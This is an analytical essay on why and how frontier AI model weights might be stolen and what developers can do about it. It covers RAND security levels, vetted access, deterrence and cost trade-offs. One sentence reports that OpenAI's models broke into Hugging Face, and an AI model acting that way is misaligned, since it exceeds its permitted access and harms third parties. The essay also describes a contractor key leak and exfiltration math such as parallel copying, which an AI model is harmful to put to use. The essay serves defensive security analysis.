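Privacy is one part of control that developers can sell. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days, even when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Paying customers could opt out of retention for the older Opus and Sonnet models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic said it would not train on the retained data. It wanted the data to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests, such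 as someone using a customer's stolen key against that customer.

Customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The company says these safeguards give customers the same privacy as zero data retention while still letting Anthropic act against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, they are available to organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. The safeguards may satisfy a bank, but they would not satisfy a foreign intelligence agency, which has no reason to trust Anthropic's promise and would still depend on the company for service.

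Freedom to modify the model is much harder to get. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic named Haiku 4.5 as the strongest model that it or its customers had fine-tuned for such uses. Its best model at the time, Opus 4.6, was two tiers higher. The developer has a reason to limit fine-tuning, because a customer who can retrain a model can also train away its refusals. A customer who needs to retrain something close to the frontier will probably choose an open-weight model.

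The same report describes Claude Gov, which comes closest to offering what a state wants. Anthropic trained it to refuse fewer national-security requests and provides it on Amazon's clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. Users need a security clearance, and Anthropic does not monitor what they do. But the strongest version was based on Sonnet 4.5, so cleared users had more secrecy but a weaker model than the public could buy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that even this much control may not satisfy a government for long.

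If a service of this kind failed, customers who had it would still move sensitive work to open-weight models or ask for the weights.

### Vetted access

Some customers mainly want fewer refusals. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for it. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Before the model launched, OpenAI planned to allow advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers and later for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

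Vetted access would suit a company like Hugging Face, which turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused to examine its attack logs. It would not help criminals, who should fail the vetting, and approved users would still work on the developer's terms. Vetting also takes staff time and can fail through a third party. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and had access for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of discovering it and that the contractors did not reach the weights. attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes what seems to be the same incident and says the outsiders got in on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release.

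Vetting restricts who may ask Mythos 5 for dangerous answers, but a thief who copied the weights of the public model, Fable 5, would also have Mythos. The two models have identical weights, and separate filters do the extra blocking on Fable. Theft is therefore more attractive to anyone who wants Mythos but could never pass the vetting.

### More copies to guard

A customer gets the most secrecy by running the model on isolated machines on its own premises. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on servers that a customer can disconnect from the internet, but the weights must then be stored on those servers. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack a developer includes targeting less secure extra copies of the weights, since a thief can steal them from the weakest site however well the others are defended.

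If thieves have a chance q of succeeding at each site in a year, and the sites are independent, their chance of succeeding at one or more of n sites is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the risk is 1% with one site and about 18% with 20 sites. The same problem applies to cloud companies. Anthropic said in its August report that its exposure grows as it adds computing from providers whose security varies.

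On-premises sales may be good business, but they expose the developer to this risk and prevent few thefts. The developer would trust an isolated copy only to customers such as banks and friendly governments, which are unlikely to steal the weights anyway. The states most likely to steal them can't buy such a copy.

Confidential computing could reduce the conflict. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip processes it, so the machine's owner can't simply read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

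### RAND's five security levels

Better security raises T, the part of c that comes from the theft itself. It works against thieves who want to save money, sell the weights or run the model in secret, because they all have to get the weights first. RAND's five security levels correspond to its five levels of attacker, and each security level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections it adds |
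|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs; login with more than a password |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that resists copying; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
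| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for copies in use; eight independent layers |

The layers matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each one, two layers leave a 9% chance of success, four leave 0.8%, and eight leave less than 0.01%. Those figures assume the layers are independent. An employee who can get past several at once, or a forgotten backup outside them all, would make the chance much higher.

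Output limits rely on a model being far larger than its answers. A server with eight B200s running Kimi K2.6 handles about 28,000 tokens a second, or roughly 110 kilobytes of text. If hardware capped the server's output at 1 megabyte a second, customers would notice nothing, but copying a 1 TB model would take more than 11 days. A thief who controlled 1,000 such servers could copy a different part from each and finish in 17 minutes, unless the developer also limited their combined output. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly hinder legitimate use.

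The experts agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require but not on the top levels. A few thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for level 5.

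### Where developers stand

Anthropic's own security standard, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's level 3. According to Anthropic's February report, ASL-3 protects against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It does not cover states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic considers anyone a sophisticated insider if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, so by its own description Anthropic falls short of that level on insider threats.

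The August report still excluded states and said that no frontier developer could withstand them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that this is no longer good enough because Anthropic now has an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends stronger protection for the industry as a whole. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that it recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and mentions RAND's level 4. thezvi doubts that the policy alone will get Anthropic there.

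OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights. OpenAI introduced stricter controls after its models broke into Hugging Face, and strengthened them once it realised that Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. These measures should raise T, but the card doesn't specify which attackers they would stop.

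Outside estimates put the leading companies at or a little below security level 3. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from about 2 to 4 depending on a model's abilities, and reserves level 4 for when AI does almost all AI research without people. The newsletter ailabwatch points out that these are recommendations rather than a plan, and finds no details that would make them credible.

### What better security costs

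Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare account of what tighter security required. In April 2026 the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Among other changes, it cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

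At an assumed $300,000 a year each, 150 engineers cost about $11 million over three months, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The delayed features probably cost more than the salaries, and reaching level 4 would cost even more, since RAND expects costs to rise steeply with each level.

Competition may lead developers to spend too little on security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. The bodies that set them up believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. For AI, Mitch and colleagues expect legally binding standards to achieve the most security but also to burden companies the most. An industry certificate would be cheaper, but companies could decline to take part, and the people designing it might set weak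 requirements to attract them.

A state may steal the weights unnoticed, so a developer can learn more about its defences by hiring people to attempt the theft, as RAND recommends from security level 4 upwards. If they succeed, the developer learns that its defences are too weak without waiting for a real theft.

### Whom punishment can reach

Punishment raises T by the thief's expected loss:

T = A + d × F

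Here A is the cost of the attack, d is the chance that the thief is caught and punished, and F is what the thief would then lose. If F is $1 billion and d is 2%, punishment adds $20 million to the expected cost of theft. Doubling the penalty adds another $20 million, but raising d to 20% adds $180 million. Better detection can therefore deter more than harsher laws, though unlike a longer prison sentence, it costs the developer money.

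Insiders have the most to fear from prosecution, since they usually live where police in the developer's country can arrest them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files about the company's AI technology. A company that steals weights is also vulnerable if it has customers abroad, because sanctions can cut it off from them.

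Criminals in a country that won't extradite them face less personal risk. Courts and police can still take down their servers, as they did with servers hosting cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. This works better against a public reseller than against a gang that keeps the weights offline and demands a ransom.

States are the hardest thieves to punish. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none had stood trial a decade later. A government can also absorb sanctions that would ruin a company. The threat of exposure might still discourage a state from sharing a stolen model widely.

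If deterrence fails, the same groups return under new names and prosecutors file charges that don't lead to arrests. A fall in known thefts could mean that deterrence is working, or only that thieves have become more careful.

### Which remedies work on which thieves

The table includes publishing a comparable open-weight model, which lowers the capability gap g for everyone.

| Remedy | What it changes | Resellers of stolen accounts | Extortionists | Companies refused service | States |
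|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | p | Lose some buyers | No effect | No effect without an account | No effect |
| Wider availability | p, for those excluded | Lose buyers who had no legal option | No effect | Strong effect, except on distillers | Little effect |
| Legal access with more control | Share of k available lawfully | Little effect | No effect | Helps only if they can open an account | Helps mainly with friendly states |
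| Stronger weight security | T | No effect on stolen keys | Strong effect from level 3 | Strong effect from level 3 | Needs level 4 or 5 |
| Deterrence | T | Disrupts visible services | Depends on where they live | Strong effect if they trade abroad | Weak effect |
| Comparable open-weight model | g | Lose some buyers | No effect on other secret models | Gives them a lawful substitute | Leaves little reason to steal |

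### A developer with $30 million to spend

Suppose a developer can spend $30 million this year on either a price cut or better protection for its weights. The figures that follow are invented.

The developer is worried about resellers. It has 250,000 subscribers who pay $100 a month, so a $10 cut uses the whole budget:

250,000 × $10 × 12 = $30 million

Resellers charge $60 a month and have 40,000 customers. The value these customers place on the reliability and privacy of a legal account is spread evenly from $0 to $40 a month. At the new legal price of $90, the quarter who value them at more than $30 will switch. These 10,000 new subscribers pay $10.8 million a year, which brings the net cost of the price cut to $19.2 million, or $1,920 per new subscriber, before the cost of serving them.

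Spending the money on weight security would win over nobody, because the resellers use stolen keys. The price cut is the better choice here, but it isn't a good one, because resellers could undo its effect by charging $50, and revoking stolen keys faster might achieve more for less money.

Now suppose the developer is worried about a state. An attempt to steal the weights would cost the state $10 million and have a 50% chance of success. The stolen model would be worth $60 million more to it than the best open-weight one. The attempt is worthwhile because

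0.5 × $60 million = $30 million

which is more than $10 million. A $10 price cut changes none of these numbers. If better security reduced the chance of success to 10%, the expected gain would be only $6 million and the state would have no reason to try. If it valued the model at $150 million, it would still try, but it would fail nine times out of ten.

Spending $30 million might improve security by much less than that. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million and the state is certain to try, the spending pays for itself once it cuts the chance of success by six percentage points. If the theft would also do $4.5 billion of harm to other people, a cut of 0.6 points would be enough to justify the spending for society as a whole. A developer that counts only its own losses would not spend the money for an improvement between those two figures.
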